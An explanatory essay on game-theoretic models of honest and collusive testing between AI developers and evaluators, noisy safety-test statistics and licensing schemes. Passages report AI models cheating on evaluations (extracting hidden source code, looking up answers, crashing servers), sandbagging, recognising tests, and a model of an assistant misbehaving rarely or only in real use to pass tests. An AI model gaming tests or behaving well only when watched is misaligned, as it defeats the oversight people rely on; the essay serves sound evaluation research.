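# Honest and collusive equilibria between AI developers and their evaluators when safety tests are noisy

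## Who tests AI models, and what would honest or collusive testing be?

In third-party AI evaluation, an outside organisation examines an AI model or the safety practices of the company that built it. The evaluator tries to find out whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help someone write attack software, and whether the company's safeguards would prevent them. It then reports a verdict that the company, its customers and sometimes a regulator rely on. Most of this work has been voluntary, though rules in the European Union and Illinois now call for some of it.

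The company being tested often chooses its evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see and sometimes pays for the work, a conflict of interest long familiar from financial auditing. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out when testing stays honest despite that pressure and when the two sides settle into mutual leniency. "Collusion" here means collusion between organisations, not between AI systems.

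### The four parties

The developer is the company that builds the model and needs a favourable evaluation to release it or to satisfy a rule. It wants to pass soon and at low cost. It also has reasons to want a safe product, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers pursue capability, speed and market position while judging whether their own systems are too risky to release. The developer knows the most about the model, including how it was trained and how much effort went into safety, and it controls much of what others can learn. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), drawing on earlier research, reports that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or receiving legal threats.

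The evaluator is the outside organisation that tests the model or audits the developer's practices. In March 2026, for example, one staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks at the AI company Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Other evaluators work remotely, sending questions to the model over the internet. Buck, writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two jobs that often share a name: generating facts, as when an evaluator measures a model's dangerous capabilities, and analysing evidence that the developer has mostly produced itself. An evaluator can be lenient in either job. It wants income, continued access and a reputation for getting things right, and these aims can conflict.

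The regulator wants to keep unsafe models off the market without testing every one. It sees reports and can sometimes inspect the evaluator's work (a "re-check"). Some governments also run their own evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute. In the game below, such an institute is an evaluator with no fee to lose.

The public includes the model's users, businesses that build on it, and anyone an accident or attack might affect. It wants safe models but has the least information about them. Often, an assessor reviews private evidence and shares only a conclusion, because the evidence is commercially sensitive. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean the term to be derogatory. The practice can be honest, but readers can't tell whether a conclusion that "things look fine" came from a careful assessment or a careless one.

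### Equilibrium, honest and collusive

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for everyone around the players, or even for the players themselves.

Suppose the developer can either take care over safety or cut corners, and the evaluator can be strict or lenient. A strict evaluator does the costly test and reports what it finds, while a lenient one passes the model regardless. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The developer takes care and the evaluator is strict in the honest equilibrium, while the developer cuts corners and the evaluator is lenient in the collusive one. Whether either equilibrium exists depends on the costs, rewards and penalties. Economists have modelled company accounts the same way.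 *The Auditor and the Firm* (2005), prompted by scandals in which firms cheated investors, often with their auditors' help, examines when an informed auditor makes honesty replace cheating as the firm's equilibrium strategy.

Developers release one model after another and may return to the same evaluator each time. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choices every round and can base their decisions on what happened in earlier rounds. If a pair of choices is an equilibrium of a single round, making those choices every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game. Repetition also makes other outcomes possible, because players can reward and punish each other. For example, a developer whose model fails can take its next one to a different evaluator.

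### Collusion without an agreement

A developer and its evaluator can collude without ever agreeing to cheat. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) uses "tacit collusion" for the ability of a small group of competing sellers to coordinate without explicit agreement and so raise their profits at consumers' expense. A developer and its evaluator are not competitors, but the idea applies to them easily enough. Each learns what the other rewards, and their coordination comes at the public's expense.

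Collusion can occur in setting the scope of a test. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company keep a commitment in form but not in substance. Their sample conclusion for a modest audit states that, within a three-week evaluation using ordinary remote access, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An honest evaluator could write that, but so could a collusive one that had accepted those limits because it guessed that nothing awkward would turn up.

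*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluators may have incentives to soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. Brundage and colleagues note that even when the fee does not depend on the verdict, an auditor may still suspect that future contracts or access depend on a favorable one. These incentives can bias evaluators without their realizing it.

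Selection can also produce leniency without any evaluator lowering its standards. If some evaluators are less demanding than others, a developer can hire the least demanding. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers may also commission one-off reviews more readily when they expect favourable results. A developer can also hold back documents. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that evaluators be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right, so that a company cannot secure a pass by withholding information. An evaluator that treats missing evidence as reassuring is lenient in the sense used here, even if it does not intend to be.

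*Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes DeAngelo's classic 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. *External Audit Quality*, a review of the literature, adds that this probability depends on competence and independence. Roughly, an auditor needs competence to discover the breach and independence to report it. A strict evaluator that misses a well-hidden fault has made an honest error in discovery. A lenient one may have found the fault and kept quiet, or it may have deliberately avoided looking, which resembles incompetence from outside. A regulator who learns that an approved model was unsafe therefore cannot tell from that fact alone whether the evaluator was lenient or unlucky.

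### Two kinds of noise

The word "noise" has two meanings in the models that bear on this question, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions.

Test noise is error in a safety test's results. Two numbers measure it. The detection rate is the probability that a strict evaluator fails an unsafe model, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that a strict evaluator fails a safe one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies overseen by competing private regulators and includes this kind of noise. In its model, a high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company with some probability below one, while a low-quality regulator is assumed never to catch one.

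Behavioural noise occurs when a player, by mistake or as an experiment, chooses something other than its best reply to the other side. For example, a developer's new head of safety might order a thorough clean-up while the developer and evaluator are colluding, or an overstretched evaluator might approve a model without running its usual tests.

Players who know the error rates can allow for test noise by working out their average payoffs and choosing accordingly. Behavioural noise is a departure from the best choice given those payoffs. It matters in the long run because a series of such departures can move a pair of organisations from one equilibrium to the other. Better testing tools reduce test noise but may not change behavioural noise.

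### An illustrative game

A small game illustrates these ideas. All its numbers are invented units of value, and none is an estimate of a real fee, fine or error rate.

A developer and an evaluator each choose without seeing the other's choice, and each wants to maximize its average payoff. The model is safe if the developer takes care and unsafe if it cuts corners. A pass is worth 10 to the developer, a fail is worth nothing, and taking care costs 3. The developer also pays the evaluator a fee of 5 whatever the verdict. The developer's payoffs leave out this fee because it would lower them all equally and change none of its decisions.

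The evaluator receives the fee of 5, and a strict test costs it 2. For real tests, Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their lowest level of audit costs around $300,000 to $600,000, with very high uncertainty. The invented test detects 60% of unsafe models and fails 10% of safe ones. Each failing verdict loses the evaluator repeat business worth 2.5, which represents future losses within a single round. This loss would vary a good deal between real organisations. In the discussion under Buck's post, a member of the research organisation Redwood Research says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

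A developer that cuts corners gives a lenient evaluator a benefit worth 2, at its own expense, perhaps through a larger contract or early access to the next model. There is a 30% chance that a re-check reveals that a lenient evaluator skipped the test. The regulator then fines the evaluator 10, which makes an average fine of 3, but the developer keeps its pass. A strict evaluator is not fined even if its verdict was wrong, because the inspector checks whether it did the work.

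When the developer is careful and the evaluator is strict, the model is safe and passes nine times in ten. The developer expects 9 from passing and spends 3 on care, which leaves 6. The evaluator collects 5, spends 2 on the test and loses 2.5 one time in ten, which leaves 2.75 on average. If the developer cuts corners while the evaluator stays strict, the developer saves the 3 but passes only four times in ten. The same arithmetic gives the payoffs for all four combinations of the developer's and evaluator's choices.

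| Developer | Evaluator | Developer's payoff | Evaluator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Strict | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 | 5 − 2 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.75 |
| Cuts corners | Strict | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 5 − 2 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Careful | Lenient | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 2 |
| Cuts corners | Lenient | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 + 2 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 |

A careful developer and a strict evaluator are in equilibrium. The developer's payoff would fall from 6 to 4 if it alone switched to cutting corners, and the evaluator's would fall from 2.75 to 2 if it alone became lenient. A developer that cuts corners and a lenient evaluator are also in equilibrium, since the developer's payoff would fall from 8 to 7 if it took care, and the evaluator's from 4 to 1.5 if it became strict. In the other two combinations, either player would gain by switching alone. For example, when a careful developer faces a lenient evaluator,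 the developer can raise its payoff from 7 to 8 by cutting corners, and the evaluator can raise its payoff from 2 to 2.75 by becoming strict.

The honest equilibrium depends on the re-check. Without it, a lenient evaluator of a careful developer would keep the whole fee of 5, compared with 2.75 for testing, and strictness would not last. The collusive equilibrium would survive even if the developer gave the evaluator no benefit. The developer would get 10 from cutting corners and 7 from care, and the evaluator would get 2 from leniency and 1.5 from strictness, so neither would gain by switching. Fear of losing business is enough to keep the evaluator lenient, so the collusion can be entirely tacit.

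Both players prefer the collusive equilibrium, which gives the developer 8 instead of 6 and the evaluator 4 instead of 2.75. Letting the evaluator commit first would not produce honest testing. In the model of Bova and colleagues, companies observe how much effort a regulator makes before they decide how safe to be, so the regulator can anticipate their choices and pick the equilibrium it prefers. An evaluator that committed first here would therefore choose leniency.

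The harm falls on the public, whose losses are not in the table. In the honest equilibrium no unsafe model reaches the market, but one safe model in ten is held back. In the collusive equilibrium every model is unsafe and every model passes. Collusion saves 3 on care, 2 on testing, 1 on safe models wrongly failed and 0.25 on lost business, or 6.25 in total. The developer and the evaluator together keep 3.25 of this and pay the other 3, on average, in fines. If an unsafe release does more than 6.25 worth of damage, collusion leaves the developer, the evaluator and the public worse off taken together than honesty would. Yet the developer and the evaluator, who could change course, are each better off continuing to collude.

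## How wrong can a safety test of an AI model be?

The invented test in the game above detects 60% of unsafe models and fails 10% of safe ones. Nobody knows the corresponding rates for the tests that evaluators run on the most capable ("frontier") AI models. To measure a detection rate, researchers need to count how many models already known to be dangerous fail the test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify which of ten specially prepared models were deliberately underperforming on tests (sandbagging), but the paper acknowledges that ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Some figures exist for related tasks. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), for example, human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged pieces of research, but also 17 of 49 benign ones.

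Even without reliable error rates, we can say where the errors come from and whether they lead to missed dangers or false alarms.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials on a model and sees no dangerous outcome. If the true rate of dangerous outcomes is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers tests of robots, puts the bound at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that the bound falls below 10% after 29 clean trials, below 1% after 299 and below 0.1% after 2,995.

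The same formula gives the chance that a dangerous model produces a clean result by luck. Most of the figures below come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab. The row for 50 trials and two of the upper bounds follow from the formula.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance if it is 1 in 1,000 |
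|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. That is enough to catch a harm that occurs once in a hundred requests, but it would probably miss one that occurs once in a thousand. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983, as Kaur acknowledges, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the reliability of a single preprint.

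Running too few trials mainly causes missed dangers. If the evaluator fails any model that produces even one dangerous outcome, running more trials makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model's true rate of dangerous outcomes is 1 in 10,000, and society would accept that rate. Over 2,995 trials, the model has a 26% chance of producing at least one dangerous outcome and being failed despite its acceptable rate.

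The 3/n rule also requires independent trials, and safety tests often don't provide them. Test writers tend to produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In the extreme case, where all 25 versions of each prompt get the same response, 520 prompts amount to about 21 trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 13%. For milder cases, statisticians divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent trials, which puts the bound near 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation. By the same logic, if an expert tries a hundred attacks and bases each on the response to the last, they count as one trial.

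Repeating a task can matter as much as adding new ones. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes an AI agent that did damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task and completed it properly in the other 27. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the task once would have an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The paper calls this result exploratory, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 33%.

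Evaluators often report that they found no evidence of a dangerous capability, which is a weaker claim than that the capability is absent. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out what the stronger claim requires. They ask when k successes in n trials justify concluding that the model's true success rate is below the threshold at which a policy would treat the capability as absent. If there are no successes, the formula above gives the number of trials needed, which is 299 for a threshold of 1%. They also describe a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is decisive. This test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

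Testing for several capabilities at once requires more evidence. If ten capabilities are all exactly at the threshold and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of error on each, it has a 40% chance of wrongly declaring at least one of them absent. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the 5% among the ten tests, which raises the requirement from 299 clean trials per capability to 528. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power to support the policy claims made with them.

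*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends lenient corrections in "uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people do something harmful. This looks like the opposite advice because the starting assumption is different. An uplift study usually assumes that the model gives no extra help until the data show otherwise, so a stricter standard of proof makes a real danger easier to overlook. The paper argues that missing a danger is worse here than raising a false alarm.

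### Elicitation and scoring

All of these calculations concern the rate of dangerous outcomes under one way of testing. Another evaluator might get the same model to do far more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of a common type in an early software test. Another group then gave the model better scaffolding, the software that supplies its tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, but the problem isn't specific to it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do.

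Weak elicitation therefore misses dangers, and extra trials don't help, because they only measure the weak method more precisely. Kaur suggests trying the method on a "positive control", a model already known to have the capability. The share of attempts that succeed on the control estimates the detection rate. According to Kaur, developers often build such models, but almost none publish the result.

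A test with a high detection rate still gives only weak evidence of safety if it also fails most acceptable models. Suppose a testing campaign finds harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 9. If the campaign instead finds harm in 85% of acceptable models, a clean result divides those odds by only 1.5. The invented test in the game finds harm in 60% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a clean result divides the odds by 2.25.

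A test can score a model too low or, if the model cheats, too high. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, searched the centre's past test records for cheating, which they define as solving a task in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement, whether or not it breaks an explicit rule. Some models had looked up answers online, and others had crashed a server when asked to exploit a specific weakness in it. Depending on the test and the type of cheating, at least 0.1% to 4.8% of records contained a success due to cheating. NIST, the agency that houses the centre, cites a much larger effect at the evaluator Scale AI, where models' performance fell by about 15% after the company blocked a website that hosted many of the answers.

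If an evaluator counts cheating as success, it may raise a false alarm by crediting a model with a dangerous skill the model lacks, but if it counts cheating as failure, it may miss a skill the model has. The choice made a very large difference in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

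METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. A time horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, and one above 270 hours would put it far ahead. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

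If a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend on how the evaluator treated cheating. An honest evaluator could defend either choice, because a model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task but has shown some skill at breaking in where it isn't allowed. METR published all three figures. A lenient evaluator could have published only the most convenient one, and readers would have had little reason to suspect anything.

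When an evaluator's own measurement fails, its verdict may have to rest partly on the developer's data. METR used other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, placed the model below the company's lower "High" threshold as well.

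### When the test differs from real use

Some models can detect that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that frontier models distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of the records from one evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

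A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered models' awareness of being tested. In one, safety-relevant behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing explicit statements of awareness had at most a small effect on the models' answers. If a model behaves better because it recognises the test, the test misses a danger.

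*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to show how misleading a safety test could be. Suppose a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if it never misbehaves, uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant that wrote insecure code at random 1% of the time would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. A strategic assistant would do better, even if it could not tell tests from real use. In the paper's simplest example, its best policy would be to misbehave about once in a thousand times, which would give it a 37% chance of passing. If it passed, it would go on to introduce about ten vulnerabilities. If it could always recognise a test, it would pass every time.

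In the intermediate case, the assistant is often unsure whether it is being tested or used, but real use is likely to contain clues that no test could. The assistant may then do best to behave well until it sees such a clue. If it does, it will pass every test, however many are run. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading these deliberately simple models as descriptions of real systems.

Evaluators can check for deliberate underperformance, but these checks can miss it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a check for unusual patterns in a model's results. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged 80% to 100% of the runs in which a model underperformed on selected questions. When the model underperformed across all questions, it flagged about a fifth of runs under two kinds of instruction and 70% under a third. Each of these percentages comes from only 10 or 11 runs.

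Even if the model behaves the same way everywhere, the test may measure the wrong thing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that evaluators can't check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. They can instead check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice quiz on making a pathogen. A model that does well on the quiz might be of little use in a laboratory, making the result a false alarm, and a model that does badly might still help with a step the quiz left out. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that they had little in common. However, the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the prompts represent actual attacks.

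### How testing effort affects delay

So far the model under test has been fixed, but developers keep releasing more capable ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model an evaluator that tries to keep up. They place all dangers on a single scale. Each new AI system has a true level of danger that nobody observes directly, and the evaluator estimates it as the highest level that its tests have detected. Sensitivity at each level, the rate at which tests detect danger there, depends on how much effort evaluators have put into tests for that level.

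A policymaker wants to know when AI systems cross some threshold. The chance that the evaluator misses a crossing is e^(−A), where A is the area under the sensitivity curve between the threshold and the system's true level. Right after the crossing, this area is close to zero and the evaluator will almost certainly miss it. As systems become more dangerous, more of the tests above the threshold can reveal the crossing, so the chance of detection rises. The evaluator therefore tends to detect the crossing late, even though every test in the model is honest.

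In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a constant sensitivity of about 0.5, the area under the sensitivity curve from 5 to 10 is 2.5, so the chance of never detecting the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If danger rises by one unit per period, the evaluator detects the crossing 1.5 periods late on average. Quadrupling the sensitivity cuts the average delay to 0.5 periods.

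Now suppose evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for levels above 6, and sensitivity there drops to 0.1. The weaker evaluator's chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40%, while the stronger one still misses it only about 10% of the time. If the threshold lies beyond the range that the good tests cover, both can miss it more than 80% of the time. The average delay can be misleading here because it includes only the crossings that the evaluator eventually detects. When the high-level tests get worse, the weaker evaluator's average delay falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27.

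Bova and colleagues expect competition between developers to produce this kind of gap. Early investment in tests keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but commercial pressure reduces the time and money for new tests, and AI systems outgrow the old ones. They recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. An evaluator that concentrates on the current level falls further behind, and one that watches only a distant threshold may not notice that systems are approaching it.

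Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise false alarms, which they recognise is unrealistic. They also say they could not work out the sensitivity of real evaluations from published results. Their numbers illustrate how delay arises but don't estimate its length.

### What a bad pass reveals about the evaluator

Large test errors can undo the honest equilibrium in the illustrative game even if the evaluator stays strict. Taking care raises the developer's chance of passing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A pass is worth 10 and care costs 3, so taking care is worthwhile only if this difference is more than 0.3. The difference is 0.5 in the example, but if weak elicitation lowered the detection rate from 60% to below 40%, the developer would do better to cut corners. False alarms also affect the evaluator, which loses business whenever it fails a model. If it failed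 more than 40% of safe models, it would do better to be lenient.

Test errors also determine how much a regulator can learn about an evaluator from a bad pass, the approval of an unsafe model. If the regulator initially believes that one in five evaluators of unsafe models is lenient, and strict evaluators detect 95% of such models, a bad pass raises the probability that the evaluator is lenient from 20% to 83%. With the game's 60% detection rate, it rises to 38%, and with a 10% detection rate, only to 22%.

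More bad passes by the same evaluator would strengthen the case that it is lenient, but perhaps too slowly. To be 95% sure, the regulator would need to see two bad passes if strict evaluators detect 95% of unsafe models, five if they detect 60%, and 42 if they detect 10%. These numbers assume that a strict evaluator's mistakes are independent. If they all result from the same weakness in its methods, the regulator would need to see even more bad passes. If strict evaluators detect only 60% or 10% of unsafe models, a regulator that punished every bad pass would usually be punishing a strict evaluator for an honest mistake, so punishment is an imprecise way to keep evaluators honest in repeated dealings.

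## Can repeated dealings keep evaluators honest when outcomes are unclear?

A regulator that punishes evaluators whenever a model they passed turns out badly will often punish honest ones, but the threat can still deter leniency. An evaluator chooses how strict to be before it knows how the model will turn out, so it has a reason to be strict if leniency makes punishment sufficiently more likely, even when strictness doesn't rule punishment out.

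Without the re-checks, leniency raises the evaluator's payoff in any single round of the illustrative game, by 2.25 (from 2.75 to 5) if the developer is careful and by more if the developer cuts corners. If the two sides dealt with each other only once, with no later consequences, the evaluator would be lenient and the developer would cut corners.

### Losing a licence after a visible failure

Now suppose evaluators need a licence, and the regulator permanently withdraws it if a model they passed fails visibly, for example in a public accident. The regulator never learns whether the evaluator ran the test. Unlike in the original game, where every careful developer's model was safe, a careful developer can now overlook a fault, which a strict test may catch. The other payoffs stay the same, and the numbers are still invented.

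Let p be the chance of a visible failure in each round if the evaluator is strict, and q the chance if it is lenient. Even p is above zero, because some faults escape a strict test. Let v be the honest profit per round, 2.75, and let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next round's payoff is worth today. A strict evaluator earns v now and keeps its licence with probability 1 − p, so the licence is worth V = v + δ(1 − p)V. Solving for V gives

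V = v/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

An evaluator that skips one test gains 2.25 and raises its chance of losing the licence by q − p. The licence it puts at risk is worth δV today. Honesty therefore pays if

2.25 ≤ δ(q − p)V.

Checking a single lapse is enough, because an evaluator that cannot gain from one lapse cannot gain from a series of them. The table shows the results when the discount factor, δ, is 0.9. Its last column gives the lowest δ at which the evaluator would not gain from a lapse.

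| p (strict) | q (lenient) | Value of the licence, V | Expected loss from one lapse, δ(q − p)V | Lowest δ for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 27.5 | 24.75 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 25% | 19.0 | 3.41 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 15% | 19.0 | 1.71 | 0.93 |
| 15% | 35% | 11.7 | 2.11 | 0.91 |
| 15% | 25% | 11.7 | 1.05 | none |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 26.3 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

If leniency always led to a visible failure and strictness never did, even a fairly impatient evaluator would be honest. If the chance of a visible failure is 5% under strictness and 25% under leniency, an evaluator that lapses loses 3.41 on average and gains 2.25, so it stays honest. If the chances are 15% and 25%, it loses only 1.05 and no longer stays honest. This is partly because the gap between the two chances is smaller, and partly because a strict evaluator now expects to lose its licence soon anyway, which makes the licence less valuable.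 Because of this second effect, chances of 15% and 35% support honesty less well than 5% and 25%, although the gap is 20 points in both cases.

If the chance of losing the licence each round is 15% for a strict evaluator (p) and 25% for a lenient one (q), leniency pays more however patient the evaluator is. An extremely patient evaluator compares its total earnings before it loses the licence. If it is strict, it earns 2.75 a round for an average of 6.7 rounds, or about 18. If it is lenient, it earns 5 a round for an average of four rounds, or 20. Whatever the discount factor, honesty can pay more only if q is more than about 1.8 times p. Weak tests bring p closer to q, because a strict evaluator that catches few faults passes nearly as many bad models as a lenient one.

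The last row is the most worrying for AI because, if the harm is a rare catastrophe, even a lenient evaluator will probably see nothing go wrong for a long time. Leniency makes a visible failure five times as likely there, the same ratio as at 5% and 25%, but the evaluator would have to be far more patient to stay honest.

### Why innocent players sometimes have to suffer

With p at 5%, a strict evaluator has a 64% chance of losing its licence within 20 rounds. Everyone can work out that it had good reason to be strict, so the regulator may be tempted to forgive it. Green and Porter (1984) show in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* why such forgiveness would undo the arrangement.

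"Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information" (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel, a group of firms that keep the price high by restricting output. Each firm sees the market price but not what the other firms produce, and the price also moves with demand, which none of them observes directly. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they start a price war, returning to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The cartel holds when the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war.

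In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand, but they start the price war anyway. If they ignored low prices, any firm could overproduce without setting off a price war, and all of them would. Similarly, a regulator that forgave evaluators whenever it believed them honest would remove their reason for being honest.

In Green and Porter's example, an industry's price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, so a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. In this model, price wars help sustain the cartel, though observers had usually read them as signs that a cartel was collapsing. By the same reasoning, a licensing system that occasionally removes a competent evaluator may be working as intended.

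Punishing innocent players is still wasteful, and a regulator can try to waste less. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006), a set of lecture notes, describes the trade-off. A lower trigger price makes price wars rarer but cheating more tempting, while longer price wars deter cheating better but cost the firms more. In the licensing example, a strict evaluator would be worth 27.5 if it never risked its licence, compared with 19.0 when the regulator withdraws licences for good. With chances of 5% and 25% and δ at 0.9, a nine-round suspension is the shortest that keeps the evaluator honest, and it raises the evaluator's value to 21.6.

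In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990) later gave a general way to look for the best scheme of this kind. They worked with payoffs instead of strategies, which can be endlessly complicated. After each outcome, a player is promised a future payoff as a reward or punishment, and the promise is credible only if that payoff comes from an equilibrium. They call a set of payoffs "self-generating" if the players can reach each one through their choices today and promises drawn from the same set. As Levin explains, the equilibrium payoffs form the largest such set.

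The licence is a small example with two possible values, V and zero. The evaluator gets V by being strict today, with a promise of V if nothing fails and zero if something does. Once it loses the licence, it gets zero every round.

Pearce and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the most efficient equilibria use only extreme rewards and punishments. Earlier, in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) found that the best symmetric equilibria of the Green–Porter cartel need only two output levels, and the price determines which one the firms produce. An elaborate scale of penalties may therefore be no better than a simple rule.

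### Why so many equilibria remain

In the standard "folk theorem", patient players who repeat a game can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends this result to players who see only a noisy public signal of each other's choices.

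Levin sets out two conditions under which sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to an efficient result. First, a change in one player's behaviour must have a statistically detectable effect on the odds of the public outcomes. Second, one player's deviation must be distinguishable from another's. Even then, the players generally cannot reach the efficient result exactly, because to earn the maximum on average they would have to earn it after every outcome, and nobody would then face any punishment for deviating.

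Safety testing may not meet the requirement to tell deviations apart. Suppose the public sees only whether a model fails after release. A failure may mean that the developer cut corners or that the evaluator was lenient, and the public cannot tell which. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) analyze a game with the same problem, with two players and two public signals, in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*. Since nobody can attribute a bad signal to one player, the response has to hurt both. Bad signals are bound to occur, so the players fall short of the efficient result however patient they are.

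Publishing failed tests would help. The public would then see three outcomes: a failed test, a pass followed by trouble, and a pass followed by no trouble. A developer that cuts corners and a lenient evaluator both cause more trouble after release, but the developer's corner-cutting produces more failed tests and the evaluator's leniency produces fewer. In the example, this difference is enough to tell the two apart over time.

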